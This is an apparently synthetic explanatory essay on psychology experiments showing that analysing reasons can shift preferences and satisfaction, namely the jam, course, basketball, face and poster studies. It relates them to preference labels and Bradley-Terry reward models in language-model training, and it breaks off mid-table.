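# How being asked to justify a preference changes the preference

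## What it means for a request for reasons to change a preference

People are often asked to explain their preferences, as when a friend asks why they liked a film or a market researcher asks why they chose a brand of jam. Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how giving reasons affects people. In several of them, people who gave reasons later rated things differently, chose differently, or felt less happy with their choice some weeks afterward. The experiments are now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and sometimes require those people to write down why.

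*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the effect with a painting by Monet. A viewer likes it on sight. When she tries to explain why, what comes to mind most easily is that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. She may then decide, at least for a time, that she likes the painting less than she thought.

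An attitude is a person's evaluation of one thing, anywhere from very bad to very good. A preference ranks one thing above another. Experimenters can't observe either directly, so they collect ratings on a numerical scale and choices in which a person can take only one option. In reasons analysis, the experimenter tells people to think about, or write down, why they like or dislike something. People in the control condition judge the same things without being asked for reasons about them. If the experimenter assigns people to these conditions at random, a reliable difference between the groups is evidence that the request changed something. But because this evidence is about groups, an experimenter who never recorded what people thought beforehand can't tell which of them changed their minds.

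### Whether the preference was there before the question

The Monet example assumes that the viewer had a preference before anyone asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments that make this doubtful, and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering.

Slovic's main evidence comes from bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered participants on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Participants chose the two about equally often, yet about 88% of the time they set a higher selling price on the bet with the big prize. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put the higher price on the other one. Slovic's explanation is that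 people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the probabilities. Economists who set out to discredit the finding mostly reproduced it. Some later made the reversals disappear in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The same thing happens without gambling. Amos Tversky, Samuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

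Slovic confines the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) extends it to shoppers, who have limited capacity to process information and often construct a preference using whatever strategy suits the task. Wilson and colleagues take a slightly different view, that people have a habitual way of evaluating things such as pictures, which a request for reasons temporarily disrupts. Experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008) partly support both views. Preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers take this to mean that people construct preferences for the decision at hand. But the return to a baseline is hard to reconcile with the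 idea that people had no preference beforehand. The baseline looks more like a habit that only partly determines what people prefer on any one occasion.

### Whether people know why they like things

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot observe what causes their preferences. If they could, being asked for reasons would probably change little. On their account, a person explains her judgement by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and she is right when the theory happens to be right. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked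 about it directly.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose such situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own guesses about what would sway people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. The studies therefore show that people make this error, but not how often.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between a person's report and the researchers' estimates from that person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists' average prediction for homes had been 0.44. Outside observers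 were less accurate than the choosers, even though they saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy.

That counts against any blanket reading of the 1977 claim. It is less relevant to the Monet, because Morris and colleagues gave participants the nine attributes and, in the home studies, told them to notice how they were choosing. Someone explaining why she likes a painting has to find the attributes herself.

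### Attribute weights

Decision theorists often write a person's overall evaluation of an option as a weighted sum:

U = Σ w_k x_k

Here x_k is how well the option does on attribute k (colour, say, or price), and w_k is the attribute weight, meaning how much that feature counts in the person's overall evaluation. To compare options A and B, let d_k be A's score on attribute k minus B's. The person prefers A when

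U(A) − U(B) = Σ w_k d_k > 0.

Now suppose that a request for reasons changes her weights from w_k to v_k. The options are the same, so each d_k is unchanged, but the comparison becomes Σ v_k d_k. The sum changes by Σ (v_k − w_k) d_k, and if that change is large enough and has the right sign, she prefers B.

An example with two attributes shows when this happens. Suppose painting A has the better overall mood (d_1 > 0), painting B has the more pleasing colours (d_2 < 0), and both weights are positive. The viewer prefers A as long as w_1/w_2, which depends on her, is greater than |d_2|/d_1, which depends on the paintings. If colours are easier to talk about than mood, explaining herself may raise w_2 relative to w_1 until the ratio falls below this threshold and she prefers B. The closer the ratio is to the threshold at the start, the smaller the shift needed to reverse her preference. If one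 painting is better on every attribute, she will prefer it whatever positive weights she uses.

The model is a simplification. A person who looks at a picture again to explain her preference may see it differently, which changes x_k as well, and we can't tell from a rating or choice alone whether x_k or its weight changed. Morris and colleagues also found that the full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants, while the rest took shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute.

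Something close to this arithmetic also occurs in the training of language models. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better; that record is a preference label. Developers fit a reward model to many such labels, so that it assigns each response a score r, and they use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians:

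P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If annotators' labels follow the formula with U in place of r, then with enough data the difference r_A − r_B approaches Σ w_k d_k. If writing a rationale (the reason an annotator supplies for a label) has changed their weights, the difference approaches Σ v_k d_k instead. The formula has no term for how the developers obtained the label, so the fitted scores reflect the new weights but don't indicate that the weights changed. Whether rationales do change annotators' weights is an empirical question.

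### Kinds of request

"Giving reasons" covers several different tasks. In the most private version, a person writes down why she likes or dislikes each option on a sheet that the experimenter assures her nobody will collect. In another, the experimenter asks her only to describe something, such as a face or a wine, and doesn't mention liking. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who had described a face from memory remembered it less well afterward, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

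Rating every attribute is different again, because the experimenter supplies the list and the person cannot skip features she finds hard to name. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) used both this task and reasons analysis to study how students chose college courses. They suggested that reasons analysis can draw attention to poor criteria, while considering many attributes can moderate people's judgements, so that the options seem more alike. In the notation above, reasons analysis changes the ratios between weights, while the moderating effect resembles multiplying all the weights by the same number between zero and one. This keeps the options in the same order but moves the Bradley-Terry probability towards one half.

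Some experimenters ask people to focus on their feelings about something without explaining them. According to Wilson and colleagues, focusing on feelings does not disrupt attitudes the way analyzing reasons does, and it can strengthen the feeling. So a finding about analyzing reasons does not extend to introspection in general.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else, and it can have an effect before a person has written anything. An annotator may also have to cite evidence by marking the passage that supports her label. She can make up a plausible reason in free text, but she can only mark a passage that exists, and even that passage may not be what caused her judgement. Real annotation work tends to combine these demands. For example, an annotator who writes a rationale that a supervisor might read has to analyse her reasons and is also accountable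 for her judgement.

### Routes from the request to the preference

Wilson and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention. People who search for reasons first find easily verbalized attributes, which are features that come to mind readily and sound plausible as reasons. They then give these attributes more weight than before and adopt the attitude that the reasons imply. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, review a related effect in economics, in which striking or surprising features capture attention and distort choice. In reasons analysis, features gain weight because they are easy to put into words, even if they are not striking.

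Mistaken reasons change a preference only if they support a different one. A person who likes a painting and wrongly credits its nice colours will go on liking it, because that reason still supports liking it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect little change for something like a can opener, where the few plausible reasons for liking it are probably the real ones.

A request for reasons can also change a preference by making people concerned about an audience. Slovic notes that choosing the option that is better on the most important attribute is easier to justify, to oneself as well as to others, than trading off several attributes. In one experiment he describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher monetary value on the upgrade, and 41% of respondents showed this reversal. The researchers guessed that choosing calls for reasons and that the reasons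 for clean air are nobler. If so, people may act as their own audience, and concern for an audience is less distinct from attention than it seems.

A request for reasons might also change how much effort people put into a choice. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1989), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, measured the effort a decision strategy takes by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. A weighted sum over nine attributes for two options takes 18 multiplications, 16 additions and a comparison. Deciding on one known attribute takes two readings and a comparison. People asked for reasons might do more of the long calculation, which could improve their judgement. They might equally tire, or favour whichever option is quicker to defend.

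Experimental design can partly separate these routes. Keeping responses private removes most of the outside audience. Having a control group write about an unrelated subject makes the amount of writing comparable. If attention is responsible, people's ratings should move in the direction of the reasons they listed. But no control group is entirely free of reasons. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people who have to choose often seek and construct reasons unprompted. If so, the experimenter's request intensifies a process that was already happening.

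### When a changed preference is a worse one

The control condition shows only what people would have said without the request, so researchers have used four standards to judge what they should have said.

Wilson and Schooler compared students' preferences among jams with experts' ratings and found that students who gave reasons agreed with the experts less. Expert opinion is a public standard that does not depend on the participants. But someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake, and Wilson and colleagues conceded two years later that nobody has grounds to criticise people who are happy with what they chose.

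Checking judgments against actual outcomes avoids that objection, but it works only for judgments that have outcomes, such as forecasts, and not for tastes. A forecast of a basketball game is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, although luck decides so many games that the test needs a lot of them.

Post-choice satisfaction, meaning how content a person is with an item some time after choosing it, lets her judge the choice herself. Theorists disagree about whether giving reasons should raise or lower it. Slovic suggested that a strong rationale might protect a patient from regret over a medical decision, whereas Wilson and colleagues predicted more regret and reported it among students who had chosen a poster after giving reasons. Slovic's own argument also points to a problem with the measure, since a person who says weeks later how much she likes something may be constructing that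 answer too. People also tend to talk themselves into liking what they have chosen, which makes regret harder to detect but more informative when it appears.

Wilson and colleagues report from earlier studies that the attitudes people express just after analysing their reasons are poor predictors of their later behaviour. That is a serious fault in a measurement meant to predict behaviour, such as labels that a developer wants to use to anticipate which responses people will keep using. But the stated attitude may still be a better guide than the behaviour to what the person should do, as when a smoker lists good reasons to stop and then lights a cigarette.

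## Jams, college courses and basketball games judged after giving reasons

Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment, the first of two studies in their 1991 paper, is the best-known test of whether analyzing the reasons for a preference makes the preference worse. Forty-nine college students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked.

### The jam study

According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, New York University psychologists who re-enacted the study for a teaching video, each student tried a spoonful of each of five jams, identified only by letter. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. An untrained taster might not notice the difference between the 11th-best jam and the 12th, but the best and the 45th ought to taste different.

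Students in the reasons condition then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The experimenter told them that the sheet was only to help them organise their thoughts and that they would not have to hand it in. Students in the control condition wrote down their reasons for choosing their university major, so the groups differed only in the subject of their reasons. The experimenter threw the sheets in the bin. A second experimenter, who didn't know which sheet a student had filled in, gave students a form to score each jam from 1 (disliked) to 9 (liked). Students dropped the anonymous forms into a covered box.

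The researchers evidently read the discarded sheets later, because they compared the reasons with the ratings. But the students had no reason to expect this, so they had little incentive to impress anyone.

To measure agreement with the experts, Wilson and Schooler correlated each student's ordering of the jams with the experts' ordering. If d is the gap between a jam's places in the two orderings, and there are no ties, the rank correlation for five jams is

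1 − Σd²/20.

Identical orderings give a correlation of 1, and opposite orderings give −1. Swapping two neighbouring jams in otherwise identical orderings gives 0.9. A student who ranks the experts' favourite last but puts the other four jams in the same order as the experts gets 0, so a change of mind about one jam can change the correlation greatly.

The average correlation was 0.55 in the control condition and 0.11 in the reasons condition, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from the psychologists Newell and Shanks's book *Open Minded*. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel add that only the control average was reliably above zero and that the difference was statistically significant.

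The size of the drop is unclear. A student who ordered five jams at random would have an average correlation of zero, but any one attempt would typically be about 0.5 away from that. Averaging over roughly 25 students per condition reduces the error to about 0.1, which gives an error of about 0.14 for the difference between the two conditions. The observed difference was 0.44, so if we allow twice that error on either side, the true drop could be as small as 0.16 or as large as 0.72. Real differences in taste among the students would widen the range. The significance test also accounts only for the chance that the researchers recruited unusual students, and not for the chance that they bought unusual jams, since every student tasted the same five.

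Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Another laboratory could settle much of this by running one with more students and more jams. The teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel presents a similar pattern, with averages near 0.6 and below 0.2. They give no sample size, so the video demonstrates the method but adds little evidence.

### The course study

Wilson and Schooler's second, larger study concerned a decision with consequences. They gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses, and the experts this time were students who had already taken them. One group wrote down reasons why they would or would not want to take a course. Another group rated, as they read, whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to take the course. The control group only read the information. All three groups then rated the courses, and the researchers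 later checked which ones they had registered for.

Wilson and Schooler found that students who rated every item showed less preference for the highly rated courses than the control group did. Students who wrote reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in their ratings. Both groups registered for the highly rated courses less often than the control group did, and for the poorly rated ones about as often. The effect on registration was also weaker among students who wrote reasons.

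Wilson and Schooler conclude that both kinds of introspection moved students away from expert opinion, but for reasons analysis that conclusion depends on the registrations. This pattern doesn't fit their theory well. If giving reasons changes an attitude for a while and the attitude then guides behaviour, the change should be easiest to see in the ratings and harder to see by the time students register. The ratings may have been too crude to show it, or the difference in registrations may be partly due to chance. Either way, the course study supports the jam result less strongly than the larger sample would suggest.

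Its main contribution is to separate two ways introspection can change a choice. Suppose a student cares mostly about teaching and gives it a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 each for timetable and workload. Course A scores 9 for teaching and 4 for each of the other two. Course B scores 4 for teaching and 7 for each of the others. Her weighted totals are 7.0 for A and 5.2 for B.

Now she writes down her reasons. Complaints about workload are easy to put into words, so her weights might become 0.3 for teaching, 0.2 for timetable and 0.5 for workload. Course A now scores 5.5 and course B 6.1, so she signs up for B. Wilson and Schooler described this shift towards poor criteria.

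If she rates every item instead, she may lose track of which information matters most and weight it all more equally, say at 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. Course A is then worth 6.3 and course B 5.6. She still prefers A, but its lead has fallen from 1.8 to 0.7, and a friend's remark or a 9 a.m. lecture could lead her to choose B. With equal weights, B would score slightly higher.

Giving reasons may lead a person to weigh criteria more equally or to shift towards one criterion. The spread of their ratings helps to distinguish these effects, because more equal weights tend to bring the ratings closer together, while a shift towards one criterion need not. In the jam study, analyzing reasons did not make students' ratings more moderate. Wilson and Schooler therefore concluded that it had changed the students' minds about which qualities of a jam were important.

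### Whether disagreeing with experts is a mistake

The obvious objection is that expert tasters train to detect and name small differences, which gives them no authority over what somebody else enjoys.

Wilson and Schooler's data support a reasonable reply. Students in the control condition had no training, yet their preferences correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The ranking therefore partly reflects what students like when nobody asks them to explain it, and students who gave reasons moved away from those preferences as well as from the experts'.

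But this reply changes the argument. If the experts matter only because ordinary students tend to agree with them, the comparison is between students who gave reasons and students left alone, and someone still has to show that the students left alone were right. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged in their 1993 paper that a change of attitude does not by itself show harm, and that the new attitude might even be better informed and less impulsive. They based their case for harm on the assumption that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences.

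Where that assumption fails, the same disruption could help. Wilson and Schooler accept that someone who starts with a poor preference may improve it by introspecting. A drop from 0.55 is also weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks, because when a group already agrees fairly well with a standard, almost anything that disturbs its judgements, including fatigue or a noisy room, will lower the agreement.

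Former students are better judges of a course than professional tasters are of which jam someone will like, because they resemble the people choosing and have sat through the lectures. Even so, a course that most students recommend may be wrong for a student who needs a different one for her degree. In a study of posters, Wilson and colleagues avoided relying on other people's taste by asking the choosers themselves some weeks later.

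In studies of how people choose cars, the results can depend on who defines the best car. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people 40 facts about four fictional cars in random order. Of those who then solved anagrams for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time deliberating. Experimenters in such studies often defined the best car in advance, sometimes by counting cupholders as equal to fuel economy. When later researchers, including Newell and Shanks, asked participants how important each attribute was to them, most had chosen the car their own answers favoured, however they had decided. A subsequent experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction under any condition tested.

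The car studies show that people can look like bad choosers when an experimenter weights the features differently than they do. These studies don't refute the jam result, because nobody in them had to write down reasons. The jam ranking is also less arbitrary than a count of cupholders, since untrained students largely shared it.

### Newell and Shanks's objections

In their critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks had already examined claims that an intelligent unconscious guides people's choices. They think popular accounts have turned the jam study into evidence for such claims, which goes well beyond Wilson and Schooler's own conclusion that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making."

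Newell and Shanks point out that the students' reasons matched their ratings very closely. A student who wrote favourably about a jam's fruitiness also rated that jam highly. Newell and Shanks take this to mean that students could report the immediate basis of their ratings, even if it differed from the experts'. They also suspect that some students made their reasons and ratings match on purpose, in case someone checked them for consistency.

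The discarded sheets and the covered box make that second suggestion less likely, though students may have wanted to be consistent for their own sake. Wilson and Schooler's theory also predicts the match, because they think people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply. If students had only been reporting a liking they formed while tasting, their ratings should have agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as the control group's did. They agreed much less, so the reasons probably influenced the ratings.

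Newell and Shanks's point about timing is harder to answer. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they had to explain their reactions from memory, with the flavours of several jams mixed together. That may have pushed them towards whatever features were easiest to recall. The control group waited as well, so delay alone can't explain the difference, but delay might make the search for reasons more harmful. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts'. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are too few to support a conclusion. If the pattern held in a larger sample, reasons analysis would be less disruptive in any task where people can still look at what they are judging.

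Another proposed explanation is limited vocabulary. Professional tasters have learned words for subtle differences between jams, whereas a student asked to explain a taste may have only a few, such as "chunky" or "tart." On this view, giving reasons does harm because the available words don't fit the thing being judged, so it should do less harm when people can say what they mean.

Finally, Newell and Shanks complain that the study doesn't explain which choices do need careful thought, or how the control group arrived at ratings so close to the experts'. They suspect that the control group was thinking and evaluating in much the same way as the experts, without being told to write it down. If so, that would undermine the popular moral that people should trust an unconscious mind, but not the narrower finding that writing reasons changed the ratings.

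### Basketball games

Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in *Effects of reasons analysis on the accuracy of predicting basketball games*, used game results as their standard instead of expert opinion. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting the American college tournament, describes the experiment. Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games played when 16 teams remained in the men's tournament, in 1995 and 1996. One group analysed and listed three reasons for each prediction. The other group was told to go by intuition and avoid drawn-out analysis.

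The group that listed reasons correctly predicted the winner in 65.2% of basketball games, compared with 70.4% for the intuitive group. The difference was statistically significant and amounts to a little less than half a game in a round of eight. Picking the betting market's favourites would have been right 78.1% of the time, more often than either group.

The market figure allows a rough estimate of what the reasons may have done. Let q be the share of games in which someone picks the favourite, and suppose that people who go against the favourite have no special skill at spotting upsets. Then

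accuracy = 0.781q + 0.219(1 − q).

An accuracy of 70.4% corresponds to picking the favourite in about 86% of games, and an accuracy of 65.2% corresponds to about 77%. On these assumptions, listing reasons led people to pick the underdog in roughly one more game in every eleven.

This fits one of Halberstadt and Levine's explanations. Good forecasters rely heavily on base rates, here each team's past record. Having to produce three reasons may bring specific knowledge to mind, such as an injury or a clever coach, which then overrides the base rate. Their other explanation is that experienced fans have an automatic skill, like riding a bicycle, which deliberate thought disrupts. Kiesler and colleagues (2001), described in the same chapter, found evidence that better fits the first explanation. The most knowledgeable people in their study predicted tournament games worst, and their stated reasons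 showed that they neglected base rates. But Kiesler's team asked participants for reasons, so we don't know how well the same fans would have predicted without giving any.

The comparison group is the main weakness of the basketball experiment. Halberstadt and Levine told that group to use intuition, whereas control students in the jam study wrote about their majors and received no advice on how to judge jam. If fans ordinarily do some analysis, the instruction to use intuition may have improved the comparison group's predictions, and the 5.2 points would then overstate the harm done by asking for reasons. Everyone also predicted the same 16 games, which is a small sample. In a year with many upsets, a group more willing to pick underdogs might have predicted more accurately.

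Singleton, Reade and Brown's *Going with your Gut* covers far more games. Its 150 participants forecast the scores of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season and could revise their forecasts before kick-off. Revised forecasts tended to be significantly worse, and people generally changed the predicted number of goals by too much. This held after allowing for each forecaster's average accuracy. People chose when to revise, and revising need not involve writing reasons. Still, the study makes it more plausible that further thought can lead a sports forecaster to overreact to details.

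A prediction also differs from a preference, since a fan can prefer a team without expecting it to win its next game. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) treat the two separately in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*. They also warn that intuitions can absorb unwanted or invalid information without people noticing, so they don't recommend always relying on intuition. The basketball result shows that asking for reasons can make predictions less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the students who gave reasons were wrong about the jams.

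### What happens to the weights

The jam and basketball experiments recorded only people's final judgments. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, tried to measure how much weight people gave each attribute. They made 64 cartoon faces, one for every combination of six features that each had two versions, such as a straight or a crooked nose. Participants rated how much they liked each face, and half of them had to think about their reasons before each rating.

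This design makes it easy to estimate how much weight a person gives each feature. Thirty-two of the faces have a straight nose and 32 a crooked one, and the other five features are balanced across the two sets. The difference between a person's average ratings of the two sets measures how much the nose mattered to her. Levine and colleagues used regression to do this for all six features at once. In a second study they used 60 college yearbook photographs. They placed these on six dimensions with multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges items so that similar ones lie close together.

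One person may care most about noses and another about mouths, so averaging the weight on noses across people could hide these differences. Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine (2003), in *Featural processing in face preferences*, explain that the 1996 study therefore sorted each participant's weights from most to least important and compared the sorted lists. They also report that allowing for combinations of features, such as a particular nose with a particular mouth, did not improve the fit, so a simple weighted sum described these judgements well enough.

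In both studies, thinking about reasons made people weight attributes less consistently. This makes more sense if different reasons come to mind for different faces than if everyone who looks for reasons settles on the same easily verbalized attribute. A person might explain one rating by the nose and the next by the mouth, each time giving extra weight to the feature she has just thought of.

Averaging many people's ratings will preserve the distortion if giving reasons leads everyone to put more weight on the same features. If people's weights shift in different directions, averaging will remove much of the distortion, although each person's own ratings will be less reliable.

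The weight people give to different features can also change without any request for reasons. In their 2003 experiments, Halberstadt and colleagues had 78 students repeatedly rate cartoon faces and 72 repeatedly rate blended photographs, after seeing each face for one or four seconds. With practice, the features that already mattered most to a person had a stronger effect on her ratings, while the others changed little. The researchers' measure compares a feature's effect with the unexplained variation in the ratings, so students may have become more consistent as well as more focused. Practice seems to have had roughly the opposite effect to analysing reasons, so it makes sense to have a control group make just as many ratings.

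The face studies don't need an outside standard, because inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants her ratings to reflect a settled taste. Inconsistency could also explain why the students who gave reasons for their jam ratings agreed less with the experts, even if they weren't drawn to any particular bad criterion.

Suppose a student's ratings combine a stable liking, with variance S, and random variation, with variance N. The random variation multiplies her correlation with the experts by √(S/(S + N)). For inconsistency alone to lower that correlation from 0.55 to 0.11, N would have to be 24 times S, so her stable liking would account for only 4% of the variance in her ratings. That is hard to believe of someone who tasted the jams a few minutes earlier. But if the true correlation after giving reasons was nearer 0.4, which is just about possible with so few students, N would only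 have to be slightly smaller than S, and inconsistency alone could explain the drop.

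## Posters chosen after giving reasons, and satisfaction weeks later

In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues let 43 female undergraduates at the University of Virginia choose a free poster, then phoned them weeks later to ask how they liked it. They recruited only women because more were available and because men and women might prefer different kinds of poster.

### Ratings and choices

Each woman sat about three metres from five posters. Two showed famous paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, which students had rated highly in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had been much less popular: a cartoon of animals rising in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats.

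Women in the reasons condition wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, with half a page for each. As in the jam study, the experimenter threw the sheet away before they rated anything. The control group wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. Then each woman rated the posters anonymously from 1 to 9, alone in the room.

Next the experimenter pretended the study was over. She said the professor had spare copies of the posters, invited the woman to take the one she liked best, and left again. The copies stood in bins, rolled up with the blank side out, so the experimenter couldn't see which one the woman had taken. The researchers found out later by counting the posters left in each bin. With nobody watching, the women had little reason to pick a poster just because it was respectable or matched what they had written.

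| Poster | Control rating | Reasons rating | Controls who took it (of 21) | Reasons group who took it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 7 | 5 |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 13 | 9 |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 1 | 2 |

The control group rated the art posters 3.2 points above the humorous ones on average. The women who gave reasons rated them only 0.6 points higher, though the Monet still had the highest average. Even so, eight of these 22 women took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 controls. This was possible because the women who gave reasons disagreed with each other more. The standard deviation of their ratings of the Monet was 2.84, against 1.66 among controls, so more of them rated a cat or cartoon poster highest.

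Both differences were statistically significant. If the 22 women who gave reasons would otherwise have chosen like the controls, only about one of them would have taken a humorous poster, so asking for reasons changed the kind of poster that roughly seven of them took home. Because the groups were small, the true rise in the share choosing a humorous poster could plausibly be anything from about 7 to 53 percentage points.

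### What the women wrote

The researchers kept the discarded sheets, and an assistant divided the writing on them into separate reasons, an average of 2.85 per poster. A fifth of the reasons concerned colour and just over half other aspects of the picture. Feelings or memories that the poster brought up made up 22%, and only 3% mentioned the artist.

The women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For each art poster the figures were 1.59 and 1.20, a difference small enough to be chance. They gave about the same number of reasons for both kinds of poster, but their reasons were more favourable to the humorous ones. Wilson and colleagues argue that these reasons can't accurately explain why students usually like posters, because students who gave no reasons overwhelmingly preferred the art. They think the good points of a funny cat photograph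 are easy to put into words, unlike the appeal of a Monet.

That is plausible, but nobody measured how easy the features were to put into words. Wilson and colleagues inferred it from what the women wrote. Researchers could test this explanation by asking a separate group of students how easily they can describe each attractive feature, then checking whether the answers predict which posters gain from reasons analysis. Women who had to examine a cartoon may instead have found more in it to enjoy, while the controls were writing about their majors. The number of reasons for and against a poster can't fully explain the ratings either, because the women listed a more favorable balance of reasons for the humorous posters but still rated the art slightly higher on average.

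A second piece of evidence looks more impressive. An assistant scored how much liking for each poster each woman expressed in her reasons. For the average woman, this score correlated 0.93 with her later ratings. The score also correlated 0.58 with which poster she took.

But we should expect a correlation of 0.93 whether or not the reasons changed anything. Suppose one woman loves the Monet on sight, writes down some justifications, and rates it 8. Another loves it on sight, but talks herself out of it while writing about the dull colours and rates it 4. In both cases what she wrote agrees with her rating, so the correlation doesn't show whether her liking produced her reasons or her reasons changed her liking. Wilson and colleagues accept that people often justify what they already feel. Some of the agreement is also close to automatic, since a woman who writes that a poster is pleasant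 has nearly given her rating already.

The random assignment is much better evidence that the task changed the ratings. But besides asking the women for reasons, the task made them look at the posters and think about them, and we don't know whether women told to study the posters in silence would also have come to like the cat posters more. The researchers also didn't record how much each woman liked the posters before she wrote. A stronger test would control which reasons came to mind, for example by asking some people only for a poster's good points and others only for its bad ones.

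### The telephone call

At the end of the semester, a different experimenter, who didn't know which condition anyone had been in, reached 40 of the 43 women by phone. Most got the call 15 to 40 days after the experiment, 25 days on average. The first eight participants had taken part the previous semester and waited about six months, but leaving them out hardly changes the result.

The experimenter asked each woman whether she still had the poster (and had her read the manufacturer's name off the bottom as proof), whether she had hung it up, and whether she planned to keep it over the summer. She also asked how much the woman liked it now, on a 10-point scale, and how much money it would take to buy it from her. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, where zero is the average of all the women and one unit is a standard deviation. They combined the first three answers into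 one measure and the last two into another, then averaged the two measures.

On the combined score, the control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26 (p = .02). The gap was about as large for what the women had done with their posters as for what they said about them, which makes it less likely that giving reasons had only made them talk more critically. A combined score varies less than a single answer, so the 0.52 gap is about 0.7 standard deviations of the combined score. With 40 people, the true difference could be as small as 0.1 standard deviations or as large as 1.4.

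Wilson and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The ratings don't fit the first, which is that giving reasons lowered the women's opinion of the posters from the start and that this low opinion lasted. Women who gave reasons had rated the poster they went on to choose at 8.4 on average, compared with 7.9 among controls, and the gap in later satisfaction remained after the researchers adjusted for those ratings.

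The other possibility is that thinking about reasons made all five posters seem much alike, so that nobody was very attached to the one she took. To test this, the researchers subtracted each woman's lowest rating from her highest. This range did not differ significantly between the conditions. The group averages for art and humorous posters did move closer together, but apparently because women in the reasons condition differed in which posters they preferred, not because each had become indifferent. With a sample of 43, the test would probably have missed a modest narrowing of the range.

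### Whether the earlier evaluation returned

Wilson and colleagues prefer the explanation that analysing reasons only temporarily changed how much weight the women gave to different features of a poster, and that the women chose their posters during that time. At home, a woman doesn't analyse her reasons each time she sees the poster, so she returns to her usual weighting, which the poster no longer matches.

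Suppose a woman choosing a poster normally gives mood a weight of 0.7 and wit a weight of 0.3. The Monet scores 9 for mood and 2 for wit, and the cat scores 3 and 8. By her usual weights, the Monet is worth 6.9 and the cat 4.5. Writing down reasons makes her think more about wit, and her weights become 0.4 and 0.6. Now the Monet is worth 4.8 and the cat 6.0, so she takes the cat. When her usual weights return, the cat is again worth 4.5 to her, less than the 6.9 she would have got from the Monet.

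If her weights had shifted only to 0.6 and 0.4, she would still have preferred the Monet, by 6.2 to 5.0. A few weeks later she would rate it 6.9, the same as if she had never given reasons. So on this account the loss of satisfaction should come from the women whose choice changed. Wilson and colleagues make the same point and note that the least satisfied women were those who gave reasons and took a humorous poster.

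| Condition and poster taken | Women reached by telephone | Rating before choosing | Satisfaction weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, art | 19 of 20 | 7.85 | 0.23 |
| Reasons, art | 14 of 14 | 8.50 | −0.10 |
| Control, humorous | 1 of 1 | 9.00 | −0.17 |
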